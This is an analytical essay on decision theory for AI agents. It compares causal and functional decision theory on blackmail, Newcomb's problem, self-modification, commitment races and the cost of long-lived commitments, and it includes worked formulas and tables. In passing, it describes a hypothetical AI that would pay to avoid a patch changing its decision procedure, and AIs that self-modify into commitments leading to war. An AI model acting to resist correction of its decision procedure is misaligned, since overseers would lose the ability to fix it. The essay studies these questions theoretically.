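# How much would commitments made before an AI existed cost it, and for how long?

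## What stays exposed after a causal reasoner repairs itself?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it knows what it wants but is unsure how the world will respond. Under most of its rules, the agent works out what would happen if it took each available act, weighs the possible outcomes by their probability, and takes the act with the highest expected value. The rules differ in how they interpret "what would happen if". Under causal decision theory (CDT), which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes as the modern academic standard, an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. It holds fixed whatever the act cannot cause, including anything other people have already decided or guessed about the agent.

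Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a rival. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. Their comparison is with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet nobody can sensibly imagine one of them giving a different sum while the other stays as it is. If a stranger holds an accurate model of the agent, the agent's choice and the model's answer are related in the same way. In symbols, where *V* is the value of the outcome and "do" means setting one variable by hand and recomputing only what depends on it:

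- CDT: pick the act *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(my act = *a*))
- FDT: pick the act *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(output of my decision function = *a*))

FDT is unfinished because, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede, nobody has a general method for working out which facts in the world depend on a given procedure's output. In the cases below, the set-up specifies which facts do, so the gap matters little.

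Here, a commitment is an arrangement that makes a party carry out a stated response even when doing so no longer benefits that party. A threat is a commitment to do harm unless someone else gives in. The two theories differ on threats because a person considering a threat will usually first ask whether the target will give in.

### A blackmailer who reads the code

Soares and Fallenstein built a case around that question, called Counterfactual Blackmail. An AI has grown rich trading on the stock market. A researcher who is known to be honest and good at predicting AI systems gets hold of its source code. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million transfer from the AI during that day will stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release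 the virus only after becoming quite sure that the AI will pay.

The virus turns the demand into a commitment. After its release, the researcher no longer has to decide whether to carry out the harm, which would cost $150 million and bring in nothing.

A CDT agent facing the released virus loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses. It can't undo the release, so it pays. The researcher released the virus because they had read the agent's code and knew it would pay. If the code had shown that the agent would refuse, releasing the virus would have been a pure loss to the researcher, so the researcher would not have done it. The agent would then have kept its $100 million. An FDT agent refuses because the procedure that makes its decision is the same one the researcher predicts.

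If the researcher puts the chance of payment at *q*, releasing the virus has an expected value of 100*q* − 150(1 − *q*) million dollars, which is positive only when *q* exceeds 0.6. A risk-averse researcher will want *q* to be much higher. So an agent can be safe from this blackmailer without being certain to refuse, as long as the researcher seriously doubts that it would pay.

Philosophers dispute whether paying is a mistake. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that FDT's defenders rely on the premise that a pattern of behavior should be judged by how good it is for the agent who has it. Causal theorists deny this premise. Their standard reply, which Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, takes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is that someone who predicts irrationality and rewards it will make irrational people rich, and that this is no evidence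 of what is rational. Meacham grants that the reply is consistent but thinks it won't persuade anyone who isn't already a causal theorist. We can assess the cost without settling this dispute, because both sides agree about who loses money.

### Rewriting at seven o'clock

Suppose the agent can also rewrite its own decision procedure before the researcher takes the code. CDT now gives good advice, which is to rewrite the procedure so that the agent refuses to pay. If the agent makes no change, the researcher will see from the code that it would pay and will release the virus, and the agent will lose $100 million. Rewriting causes the researcher to do nothing, because it changes the code the researcher is about to read. An agent that follows CDT therefore has a $100 million reason to stop following it in cases of this kind.

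Philosophers had noticed the human version of this before anyone applied it to software. Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), splits such puzzles into two stages, before and after the predictor has gathered the information it uses. In the first stage a person can still influence what the predictor will do and should commit to the behavior it rewards. Burgess holds that the causal answer is the rational one once that stage is over. Meacham calls the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future plan "binding", and an AI that can rewrite its own code has that ability to an unusual degree.

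When the agent rewrites itself matters a great deal, as Soares and Fallenstein show with an agent that will be copied exactly and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Before the copying, the agent expects that rewriting itself to cooperate will make both players cooperate and get it 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it expects that rewriting itself will change only one player, so it remains a defector. Its preferences are the same at both times, but after the copying it can no longer causally affect what the other player does.

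Soares and Fallenstein generalize from this that a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time *t* will become one that, from then on, does what would have been best according to a causal calculation made at *t*. The repaired agent, which forum writers call Son-of-CDT, does well against predictions that begin after *t* and badly against those that began earlier.

The weakness is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if they predicted that the agent would take only that box. A CDT agent reasons that box B is already full or empty, so it should take both boxes and get $1,000 more either way. The predictor has almost always predicted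 this and left box B empty.

Suppose the agent can rewrite itself at 7:00. If the predictor will read its code at 7:05, the case is like the blackmail above. Becoming an agent that takes one box will cause the predictor to fill box B, so the agent makes the change. But suppose the predictor read the code at 6:59 and worked out from it how the agent would rewrite itself. At 7:00 the agent has to decide how its new code should deal with this earlier predictor. If box B is full, a line of code for taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If box B is empty, the line yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way the line adds $1,000, so the agent writes it in as an exception. The predictor foresaw this and left box B empty.

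With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected takings are as follows.

| | Predictor reads the code at 7:05 | Predictor read the code at 6:59 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent that never rewrites itself | both boxes, $11,000 | both boxes, $11,000 |
| Repaired agent | one box, $990,000 | both boxes, $11,000 |
| FDT agent | one box, $990,000 | one box, $990,000 |

None of this requires near-perfect prediction. With these sums, an agent that predictably takes one box does better on average once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. Soares and Fallenstein give the more ordinary example of programmers who can tell with 90% accuracy whether their own system will cooperate with them. They also describe a version of the blackmail case, Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher works from the agent's original code and the agent still pays.

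### Why the agent does not simply build an FDT successor

The exception looks perverse, but a CDT agent sees no reason to drop it, because a choice made at 7:00 can't affect what a predictor did at 6:59. One objection is that if the agent turns itself into a plain one-boxer at 7:00, with no exception, a good predictor will have known that at 6:59 and filled the box. This argument lets the later choice settle what the predictor did earlier. An agent that accepted it would already have abandoned CDT and would have taken one box from the start.

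A participant in one online discussion took a different approach, using a CDT agent that wants only to make paperclips. The agent can keep control, hand over to a successor with the 7:00 exception, or hand over to a successor that follows FDT without exceptions. The FDT successor would collect more money from the early predictors and so make more paperclips. Since the CDT agent can create that successor, by its own standard it ought to do so.

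Launching an FDT successor does not change whether early predictors filled their boxes. With those boxes fixed, the successor with the exception gets $1,000 more each time than the FDT successor, and the two do equally well against every later predictor. A causal comparison therefore favors the successor with the exception, even though agents of that kind end up poorer. The participant later conceded having assumed that the launch would make the predictor look again and refill the box. When predictors do look again, the exception never applies, because the new prediction comes after the launch.

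This answer assumes that the agent can write any code it likes, including exceptions. If it had to either remain a CDT agent or become an FDT agent outright, each early Newcomb prediction would count as $1,000 forgone and each later one as $979,000 gained, so it would choose FDT unless it expected more than 979 early predictions for every later one. The balance is much tighter with the blackmail figures. Refusing to pay when a virus is already loose costs an extra $50 million and deterring a future one saves $100 million, so two early blackmailers for each later one would be enough to put the agent off FDT. An AI that can choose only between whole decision theories might therefore end up better protected than one with complete control over its own code.

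All of this concerns an ideal agent. Soares and Fallenstein say that a true CDT agent is impractical, since it would need complete knowledge of the world and would have to evaluate every possible act. They study it because practical methods that approximate causal reasoning would also approximate its faults.

### What the cutoff follows

The time of self-modification is a convenient cutoff, but causal dependence decides each case. Suppose an agent rewrites itself at 7:00, and two people try to predict what it will do at 9:00. One reads a log of everything the agent has done since 7:00. The other sits in a sealed room with a copy of the code taken at 6:59 and uses it to work out the rewriting and all that follows. They reach the same prediction at the same minute. The repaired agent will take one box against the reader of the log, because the rewriting helped to cause that prediction. It will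 take both boxes against the person in the sealed room, whose prediction would have been the same whatever physically happened at 7:00. The agent also stays exposed to a decision made at 7:01 in a place that no signal from the rewriting could yet have reached.

Later upgrades do not move the cutoff. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that if the repaired agent creates further agents, they will all keep the same cutoff. This follows from the rule that Soares and Fallenstein derived. The repaired agent judges every further change by the calculation made at the original cutoff, and by that calculation the exception is still worth having.

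How exposed the agent stays depends partly on how soon it rewrites itself. Suppose its makers switch it on at 6:00 and it rewrites itself at 7:00. It stays exposed to anyone who reads its code and commits to a threat during that hour. Had it rewritten itself in its first second, almost nobody could have committed first. Its makers could do better still by building an agent that refuses threats from the start. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT itself recommends this to anyone building an agent that may later face ordinary blackmail.

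Binding itself quickly doesn't help a causal agent against a commitment made before it was created, because its choices cannot affect anything that happened before it existed. Meacham imagines a Newcomb predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. Even if the agent can bind herself from her first moment, she cannot influence that prediction, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Choosing a whole plan in advance instead of choosing act by act doesn't help either. Meacham describes one such rule, "committal decision theory", which picks the acts an agent would have bound herself to if she could. Soares and Fallenstein consider a similar version of CDT that selects policies, and they find that it refuses ordinary Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in the retro case.

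A causal reasoner that repairs itself is still exposed to pre-existing commitments, meaning those that do not causally depend on its self-modification, especially those made before the AI existed. Its residual exposure is the amount it loses to them. An FDT agent would also suffer some of this loss, because refusing does not deter a party that would have committed regardless of what it expected the target to do. The excess loss is the part an FDT agent would have avoided. It is $100 million in a single round of blackmail based on the original code, and it averages $979,000 in the 6:59 version of Newcomb's problem.

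These losses are for single encounters, so the total also depends on how many encounters there will be. Early self-repair does not settle this, because every successor inherits the exception, and the person in the sealed room was still making predictions two hours after the cutoff. If the pre-existing commitments run out one by one and no new ones are added, the AI's losses may be large but will eventually stop. If some commitments never lapse, or if people can go on adding to them, the AI keeps losing for as long as it or its successors exist.

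## Which commitments exploit a flaw, and which would bind any agent?

How much of the remaining exposure comes from CDT depends on why the other party committed. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher released the virus only because the AI's code showed that it would pay. A second researcher with the same virus and demand might hate automated trading and release the virus even against an AI that was certain to refuse. That release would not depend on the AI's decision procedure, so an FDT agent would pay, just as a CDT agent would, and lose $100 million rather than $150 million.

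The first researcher made a predictive commitment, one they made because they expected the target to give in. The second made a blind commitment, one they would have made whatever they expected the target to do. Whichever theory an agent follows, if it recognizes a blind commitment, it does best to give in whenever meeting the demand would be less bad for it than the harm, so only predictive commitments can produce excess loss.

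The maker's motive doesn't reliably show which kind a commitment is. A criminal who sends the virus to a thousand trading firms wants money and expects some of them to pay. But if the criminal would have sent it to all thousand even knowing that one AI among them would refuse, the commitment is blind for that AI. The maker's skill also matters, because a party that can't tell refusers from payers has to treat them alike, so refusing does little to deter it. Consistent with this, Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, finds that an FDT agent's free ability to commit itself works better the more predictive power its opponent has.

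### What refusing saves

An AI will often be unable to tell which kind of commitment it faces, so it needs one policy for all those that look alike. The formula below is original arithmetic, although Yudkowsky and Soares work through a special case of it. Let:

- *D* be the demand, meaning what the target loses by giving in
- *L* be the harm to the target if it refuses, where *L* is larger than *D*
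- *s* be the share of these commitments that nobody would have made against a target known to refuse

An agent that always yields loses *D* per commitment. If it always refuses, a share *s* of the commitments never comes about and it suffers the harm from the rest, which averages (1 − *s*)*L*. Refusing is therefore better only when *s* exceeds 1 − *D*/*L*. An FDT agent adopts whichever policy is cheaper, while a repaired agent facing pre-existing commitments always yields. The difference between them is the excess loss:

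excess loss per commitment = *D* − (1 − *s*)*L*, or zero if that is negative

With the blackmail figures, *D* is 100 and *L* is 150, so the threshold for *s* is one third. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| *s* | Cost of always yielding | Cost of always refusing | FDT agent's policy | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | refuse | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 15 | refuse | 85 |
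| 1/3 | 100 | 100 | either | 0 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 120 | yield | 0 |

When *s* is 0.2, a CDT agent still loses $100 million per commitment, but an FDT agent loses the same amount, so changing the AI's decision theory would save nothing.

The special case in Yudkowsky and Soares is called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each side, unless the target wires $1,000 within a day. She starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, but with probability 0.09% she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. Her mistakes hit refusers just as a blind commitment would, so 1 − *s* is 0.09%. Refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. The break-even error rate is *D*/*L*, or 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011%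 as a rate at which the agent would pay, which looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

So an FDT agent sometimes gives in to threats. When the harm is a thousand times the demand, the agent refuses only if refusing would prevent more than 99.9% of such threats, and in this example it saves just $100 by refusing. Small demands backed by enormous harm therefore produce little excess loss unless nearly all of them are predictive. Greedy demands, where *D* is close to *L*, produce more because the agent loses only slightly more by refusing than by giving in.

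The formula assumes that the AI can't tell the two kinds of commitment apart and that it either always yields or always refuses. Relaxing either assumption raises the excess loss. An FDT agent that could recognize blind commitments would pay those and refuse the others, at an average cost of (1 − *s*)*D*. The excess loss would then be *sD*, which is $90 million when *s* is 0.9 and $20 million when *s* is 0.2. Knowing why a party committed is therefore worth money to an FDT agent, but not to a repaired agent facing an old commitment, which pays either way.

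Randomizing also helps a little. An AI that visibly pays at random 59% of the time stays below the original researcher's 60% threshold, so it still deters someone like the researcher. Against a blind commitment, it loses about $120 million on average, compared with $150 million if it always refused. If every predictive party has the researcher's payoffs and can see the AI's odds of paying, the excess loss rises to about $88 million when *s* is 0.9 and $4 million when *s* is 0.2.

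### Parties that make themselves unable to negotiate

An FDT agent pays when it believes a commitment is blind, so anyone who wants its money has a reason to make their commitment look blind. The most thorough way to do this is to become unable to negotiate. Forum writers call such a party a rock, after the image of a rock with an ultimatum painted on it. Nothing the target does will change the rock's behavior, so refusing appears pointless.

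The worry about rocks is part of a larger one that Kokotajlo (2019) set out in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to anyone who has credibly threatened them first. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, and may do so before it has thought carefully. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs rewrite themselves to punish bullies but define a fair bargain slightly differently. When they meet many years later, each counts the other as a bully, and they end up in all-out war. Kokotajlo presents this as a possibility that deserves study, but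 doesn't claim that it is the likely outcome.

A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that the race is much less dangerous than this (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It said neither side needs to hurry, because each only has to settle its commitment before it looks at the other's. Suppose two parties are dividing a pie. If each claims 49%, both get what they claimed. If each claims 51%, they punish each other by destroying part of the pie, but under the post's penalty rule each still gets 47%, so each loses only a few percent from a small misjudgment.

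On this account, rocks win only in thought experiments. A party with real power is too complicated for others to know in advance that it has become a rock. If the rock is a simple device, something smarter built it, so the target is dealing with the builder.

A commenter gave a different reason for standing firm, using the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The commenter argued that refusing an unfair offer from a rock punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. The rock can no longer respond, but that doesn't matter because the negotiation is with whoever made that decision.

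An agent that becomes a rock because targets give in to rocks is making a predictive commitment, even if the resulting rock is inert. Suppose the sum is $100, a fair split is $50 each, and the rock demands $90. Compared with the fair split, the target loses $40 by giving in and $50 by refusing. By the formula, refusing is better if more than a fifth of such rocks would have stayed ordinary negotiators had they expected a refusal.

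The commenter also considered rocks whose makers hide the rocks' origins. If most rocks are former bargainers in disguise, targets will come to suspect and refuse every rock, and the disguise will stop working. With the blackmail figures, the formula implies that an FDT agent refuses all threats that look blind once more than a third of them are disguised, so disguised threats are profitable only below that share. A repaired agent pays when faced with pre-existing threats, no matter how many are disguised.

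Four days after publishing, the post's author announced a possibly fatal flaw in the original argument. The author hadn't explained why a party shouldn't add an exception to its own commitment, giving in to any agent that became a rock before that agent could have known about the exception. The exception improves the party's dealings with those rocks without encouraging anyone to become one, because it excludes everyone it could have influenced. But if everyone adds it, becoming a rock may be the winning move after all for those who do it without knowing that it wins.

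This exception closely resembles the one a repaired agent makes for predictions that predate its cutoff, but it excludes more parties. A repaired agent refuses only parties that its rewriting causally affected, while the post's exception also excludes anyone who foresaw the exception by reasoning about the agent. A rock's commitment is blind if it was made without any knowledge of how targets would respond, and giving in to such a commitment is not a mistake under either theory.

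It is hard to tell which commitments were made without any idea of how the target would decide. The post's author suggested one way in which the commenter might still be right. A mind too simple to simulate the target could still imagine some of the simpler reasoning behind the target's decision, and that reasoning could influence the mind's own choice. Someone who commits to a threat decades before any capable AI exists cannot model a particular AI, but may well assume that threatened parties usually pay. FDT has no general method for deciding whether that rough assumption depends on the AI's decision procedure. If it does, *s* could be close to 1 and the excess loss close to *D*; otherwise, *s* and the excess loss are both close to zero. FDT therefore doesn't settle where between zero and *D* the excess loss falls for commitments made in ignorance of the AI.

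### Rewards that never arrive

A pre-existing commitment can also be a standing offer that pays only agents predicted to cooperate, as in Newcomb's problem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that follows causal decision theory, takes both boxes, and later regrets following the theory.

A similar calculation gives the loss from missing a reward. Let *R* be the reward, *c* what the agent gives up by cooperating, and *r* the amount by which being a cooperator raises the chance of the reward. Cooperating is worthwhile when *rR* exceeds *c*, and an agent that doesn't cooperate then misses out on *rR* − *c*. In Newcomb's problem, *r* is 0.98, because being a one-boxer raises the chance of a full box B from 1% to 99%, and *c* is the forgone $1,000, which gives the $979,000 excess loss found earlier. If the offer were blind and everyone got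 the reward, *r* would be zero and no agent would miss anything. So the whole loss from a missed reward is excess loss, whereas any agent would bear part of the loss from threats.

Missed rewards also do less harm than threats, which leave the AI worse off than if nobody had ever thought about it. An AI that misses a reward is no worse off than if the offer had never existed, and in Newcomb's problem it still gets $1,000. How much missed rewards add to the AI's exposure depends on how many such offers exist. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that cases structurally like blackmail or the Prisoner's Dilemma may come up a lot but that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours. His claim about Newcomb's problem is plausible for people, because strangers can seldom predict their choices well. It is less certain for an AI whose code other parties can read,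 though nobody has shown that anyone is making such offers.

### A bad situation or a bad choice

Causal theorists can accept these sums and still hold that an AI that pays the blackmailer is making the best choice available in a bad situation. In Schwarz's example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to attract blackmail. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the blackmail has already happened and avoiding it "isn't on the table."

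The example is less damaging to FDT than it first seems. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, an FDT agent refuses to pay the dollar only when fewer than one refuser in a million would be blackmailed anyway, so it would pay any ordinary blackmailer. Schwarz's objection still applies to a blackmailer that reliable, and he admits that neither side can prove its verdict in that case from premises the other accepts.

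Schwarz's other argument is about how to judge which theory does better. Once the virus is loose, a CDT agent loses $100 million and an FDT agent loses $150 million, so the CDT agent does better in the situation both are actually in. The same is true in a version of Newcomb's problem where box B is transparent, because taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more whether it sees a million dollars in box B or nothing. Replying to a reader, Schwarz grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about.

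Excess loss is an average of the kind Schwarz sets aside, because it counts in an agent's favor the threats it never receives. That makes it a weak basis for arguing about what is rational, but the right measure of what an AI stands to lose over its lifetime. Schwarz says that an engineer building an agent to do well over its whole life would count these effects.

FDT agents can do worse than others even by the engineer's standard. For example, someone might punish agents simply for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such cases are unfair, and they claim an advantage for FDT only in problems where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions. Causal theorists answer that Newcomb's problem isn't fair either, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz adds a case without punishment. A man knows that having children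 would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have existed, so FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and has a better life. The formula for excess loss leaves out losses like this one.

Schwarz also describes how changing what an agent wants could let it resist blackmail without giving up CDT. An agent with enough pride would rather see the blackmailer ruined than pay. In the virus case, its pride would have to be worth more than $50 million to it, the difference between the harm and the demand. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and miss those rewards. It would also lose $150 million to each blind commitment unless its pride were selective.

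A repaired agent has no causal reason to give itself this pride toward threats others have already made. But its makers might build in a general dislike of blackmail to protect it from future threats. If that dislike also covers old threats, the agent will refuse those too, and anyone who foresaw this would have had no reason to threaten it.

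## How would one calculate whether the loss is bounded?

The excess-loss formula gives an AI's loss from one encounter with one commitment. Whether the losses end also depends on how many commitments there are, how long they last and how much they take. "Bounded" can therefore mean that the number of commitments is finite, that the AI loses resources for only a finite period, or that the losses never take more than a certain share of its resources.

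A loss can be bounded in one of these ways and not in another. A single demand that never lapses involves only one commitment, but the payments never end. A threat could take everything an AI owns in one afternoon, so the loss would be brief but total. If an AI pays $1 million a year forever, its total payments grow without limit, but they become a negligible share of its wealth if that wealth keeps doubling.

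### Paying once and paying every year

In the blackmail cases that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the researcher demands a single payment of $100 million. If every demand is like this, a finite number of commitments can cause only a finite loss. A hundred of them would cost at most $10 billion. The expected cost is lower because some commitments will lapse before the AI encounters them. Suppose the AI encounters any given commitment at a rate of 0.1 per year, or about once in ten years. If the commitment has a half-life of 2 years, the AI has a 22% chance of encountering it before it lapses. With a half-life of 50 years, the chance is 88%. The second commitment lasts 25 times as long on average, but its expected cost is only about four times as high.

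Other demands recur, such as a yearly fee or a restriction that causes the AI some loss every year it complies. A commitment of this kind that lasts 25 times as long causes 25 times the loss, so the calculation has to include both the number of commitments and how long each one lasts.

### From one year's demand to a total

The model below is original arithmetic built on standard results. For one recurring commitment, let:

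- *d* be the yearly demand
- *h* be the expiry rate, which the model treats as constant
- *r* be the discount rate, meaning how much less the AI values a dollar for each year it has to wait (the *r* in the earlier calculation for rewards was something else)
- *g* be the yearly growth rate of the demand

Start with a demand that doesn't grow. The chance that the commitment is still in force after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and a dollar paid then counts as e^(−*rt*) dollars today. Multiplying the two by *d* and adding up over all future years gives:

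expected cost = *d* / (*r* + *h*)

Expiry and discounting have the same effect here, so their rates add. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) likewise argues that a risk-neutral recipient should discount a reward exponentially if the risk of its failing to arrive has a known constant rate. When *r* is zero, the expected cost is the yearly demand times the commitment's average lifetime, 1/*h*.

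Some demands grow with the payer, as a tax on profits does. If the demand grows at rate *g*, the formula becomes:

expected cost = *d* / (*r* + *h* − *g*)

The expected total loss is finite only when *r* + *h* is greater than *g*. Otherwise each year adds at least as much to the total as the year before, and only the size of the AI's resources limits the loss.

The expected excess loss is this total multiplied by the chance that the AI ever meets the commitment and by the share of the demand that an FDT agent would have avoided. The first factor is needed because most laws and threats will never concern the AI. The second comes from the excess-loss formula, and is 85% with the blackmail figures if 90% of commitments are predictive. An infinite total stays infinite unless one of these factors is zero. The same calculation applies to standing offers, with the yearly missed reward in place of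 *d*.

### A hundred imaginary commitments

In this illustrative example, an AI faces 100 commitments, each requiring $1 million a year. Ninety have a half-life of 2 years and ten have a half-life of 50 years. The discount rate *r* and the growth rate *g* are both zero. Each commitment's expiry rate is 0.693 divided by its half-life.

| Group | Expiry rate per year | Average lifetime | Expected cost of the group |
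|---|---|---|---|
| 90 with a half-life of 2 years | 0.347 | 2.9 years | $260 million |
| 10 with a half-life of 50 years | 0.0139 | 72 years | $721 million |

The total loss is about $981 million, and a tenth of the commitments account for about 74% of it. The loss is bounded in both number and time. On average, the last of the ten long-lived commitments lapses after about 211 years.

Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of meeting each commitment, and that the excess share is 85% throughout. The expected excess loss is then $167 million, of which $123 million comes from the long-lived group. If those ten were blind, only the other $44 million would be excess loss. So anyone estimating how many commitments are predictive has to check the long-lived ones separately. Counting all hundred equally could give a figure of 90% predictive even if the remaining 10% were the long-lived commitments, which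 account for most of the expected loss.

### Why the survivors keep lasting longer

It would be easy to underestimate this total by watching how fast commitments lapse at first. At the start, the average expiry rate across all hundred is 0.313 per year. Anyone who assumed that this rate would continue would expect a total cost of $319 million, less than a third of the true figure. The average falls as the short-lived commitments drop out:

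| Years elapsed | Short-lived commitments left | Long-lived commitments left | Average expiry rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 9.3 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 0.095 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 7.6 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.014 |

The average rate at which commitments end can fall without any single commitment becoming more durable. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, explain this effect for populations of people, animals and machines. The members at highest risk leave first, so the average rate among those remaining moves toward the rate of the most robust group. In their simplest example, 80% of a population leaves at a rate of 0.06 and the rest at 0.01, so the average falls from 0.05 toward 0.01. They suggest this may be why released prisoners become less likely to reoffend over time. There may be two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible",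 and neither has to be changing.

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how the statistician Frank Proschan studied the intervals between failures on several planes.

The failure rate in the pooled data fell over time, but each plane's data fitted a constant rate, which differed from plane to plane. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* adds that this kind of falling population rate has often misled researchers.

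The effect matters most for commitments that are already old when the AI appears. Suppose someone made the hundred commitments twenty years before the AI was switched on. About 92 of them will have lapsed by then, but 56% of the original expected cost, or $547 million, will remain.

### When nobody knows the expiry rate

The example assumes known half-lives, but a real commitment's expiry rate will be uncertain. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) shows that uncertainty about a single rate works like a mixture of many rates. Ord derives the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to go on lasting, for something whose expiry rate is constant but unknown. Each year it survives is evidence against the higher rates, so its expected remaining lifetime grows even though its actual rate stays the same.

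Suppose a commitment costs $1 million a year until it expires, and its expiry rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5 per year. Without discounting, its expected cost is infinite, even though it is certain to end. This is because the chance of surviving *t* years eventually shrinks only as 2/*t*. The commitment has about a 2% chance of lasting a century and a 0.2% chance of lasting a millennium, and summing such chances over all years gives an infinite expected lifetime. Using only the average expiry rate, 0.25, would wrongly give an expected cost of $4 million.

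The result depends on rates arbitrarily close to zero. Ord points out that if the rate is sure to be above some floor, survival eventually falls exponentially. In this example, a floor of one in a thousand per year reduces the expected cost to about $12.5 million. Discounting at 5% without any floor reduces it to $4.8 million. The discount rate may itself be uncertain, in which case Weitzman argues in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) for using the lowest possible rate for the far future.

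The loss also depends on whether a commitment becomes more or less likely to lapse as it gets older. If the chance of lapsing rises steadily with age, Ord's results imply a finite expected lifetime even with no floor. A law might become more likely to lapse as the circumstances it was written for disappear. But if people build other arrangements around the law, it might become less likely to lapse, and assuming a constant rate would then understate the loss.

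A commitment that can never lapse has an expiry rate of zero. Vaupel and Yashin discuss populations in which one group is immune and never leaves. Similarly, one commitment in a hundred that never lapses would be enough to make payments continue forever. Discounting at 5% would still limit its expected cost to $20 million, provided the demand didn't grow.

### When wealth grows faster than commitments lapse

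If we discount the same hundred commitments at 5% and let each demand grow at 10% a year along with the AI's wealth, the ninety short-lived commitments still have a finite expected cost, now about $303 million. For the ten long-lived ones, *r* + *h* is about 0.064, less than the growth rate of 0.10, so their total expected cost is no longer bounded. In today's money, it reaches $1.4 billion after 50 years, $10 billion after 100 and $381 billion after 200.

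Each of the ten commitments will still lapse eventually. Half lapse within 50 years and cost no more than $224 million each in today's money. But about one such commitment in a thousand would last more than 500 years and cost more than a quintillion dollars. The average cost is infinite because, over time, a commitment's cost grows faster than its chance of surviving shrinks. No AI could pay such sums, so either the growth would have to slow or the loss would be capped at what the AI owns.

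The share of wealth lost is a more useful measure. Suppose the AI starts with $10 billion, so that each commitment takes 0.01% of its wealth per year. The hundred commitments are expected to last a combined 981 years. Taking 0.01% that many times leaves the AI about 9% poorer than it would otherwise have been. The AI never makes up the gap after the payments stop, because the money it paid out would have kept growing.

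If the AI's wealth grows at 10% forever and the AI discounts it at 5%, its whole future wealth has an infinite present value, and only for that reason can a 9% loss have one too. If the AI instead discounts at the rate its wealth can earn, *r* equals *g* and the formula reduces to *d*/*h*, which is finite for any known expiry rate above zero. Whether the loss in dollars converges therefore depends as much on the choice of discount rate as on the commitments.

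The loss could exceed 9% under other assumptions. A thousand commitments in the same proportions would take about 62% of the AI's wealth. A single demand for 0.01% a year that never lapsed would eventually take nearly all of it, though taking half would require about 6,900 years. If the original hundred demands stayed at $1 million a year while the AI's wealth grew, they would cost it only about 2.9% in the long run.

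### When a renewed commitment is still an old one

The AI won't shorten these lifetimes by giving up its exception for old commitments. Soares and Fallenstein note that a CDT agent about to face Retro Blackmail might pay as much as $49 million to avoid a patch that would make it refuse, because refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying. By the same reasoning, if a commitment with a 50-year half-life demanded $1 million a year and threatened $1.5 million a year in harm for refusing, the agent would pay up to about $36 million to keep its exception for that commitment. The loss therefore lasts until other people let the commitments go, so its duration depends heavily on what happens when a commitment comes up for renewal.

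A renewal counts as new for the repaired agent if the renewal causally depends on the self-modification. Suppose lawmakers must re-enact a measure every five years, and they first examine how the AI now makes decisions. They find that it will refuse if they renew the measure in the hope that it will give in. If that hope was their only reason to renew, they let the measure lapse. The AI then pays for at most five years, and the expected cost of a long-lived commitment falls from $72 million to about $4.8 million.

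Some treaties, however, renew automatically unless someone cancels them. If nobody reconsiders such a treaty in light of what the AI has become, renewal only extends the old commitment, and the AI's loss continues.

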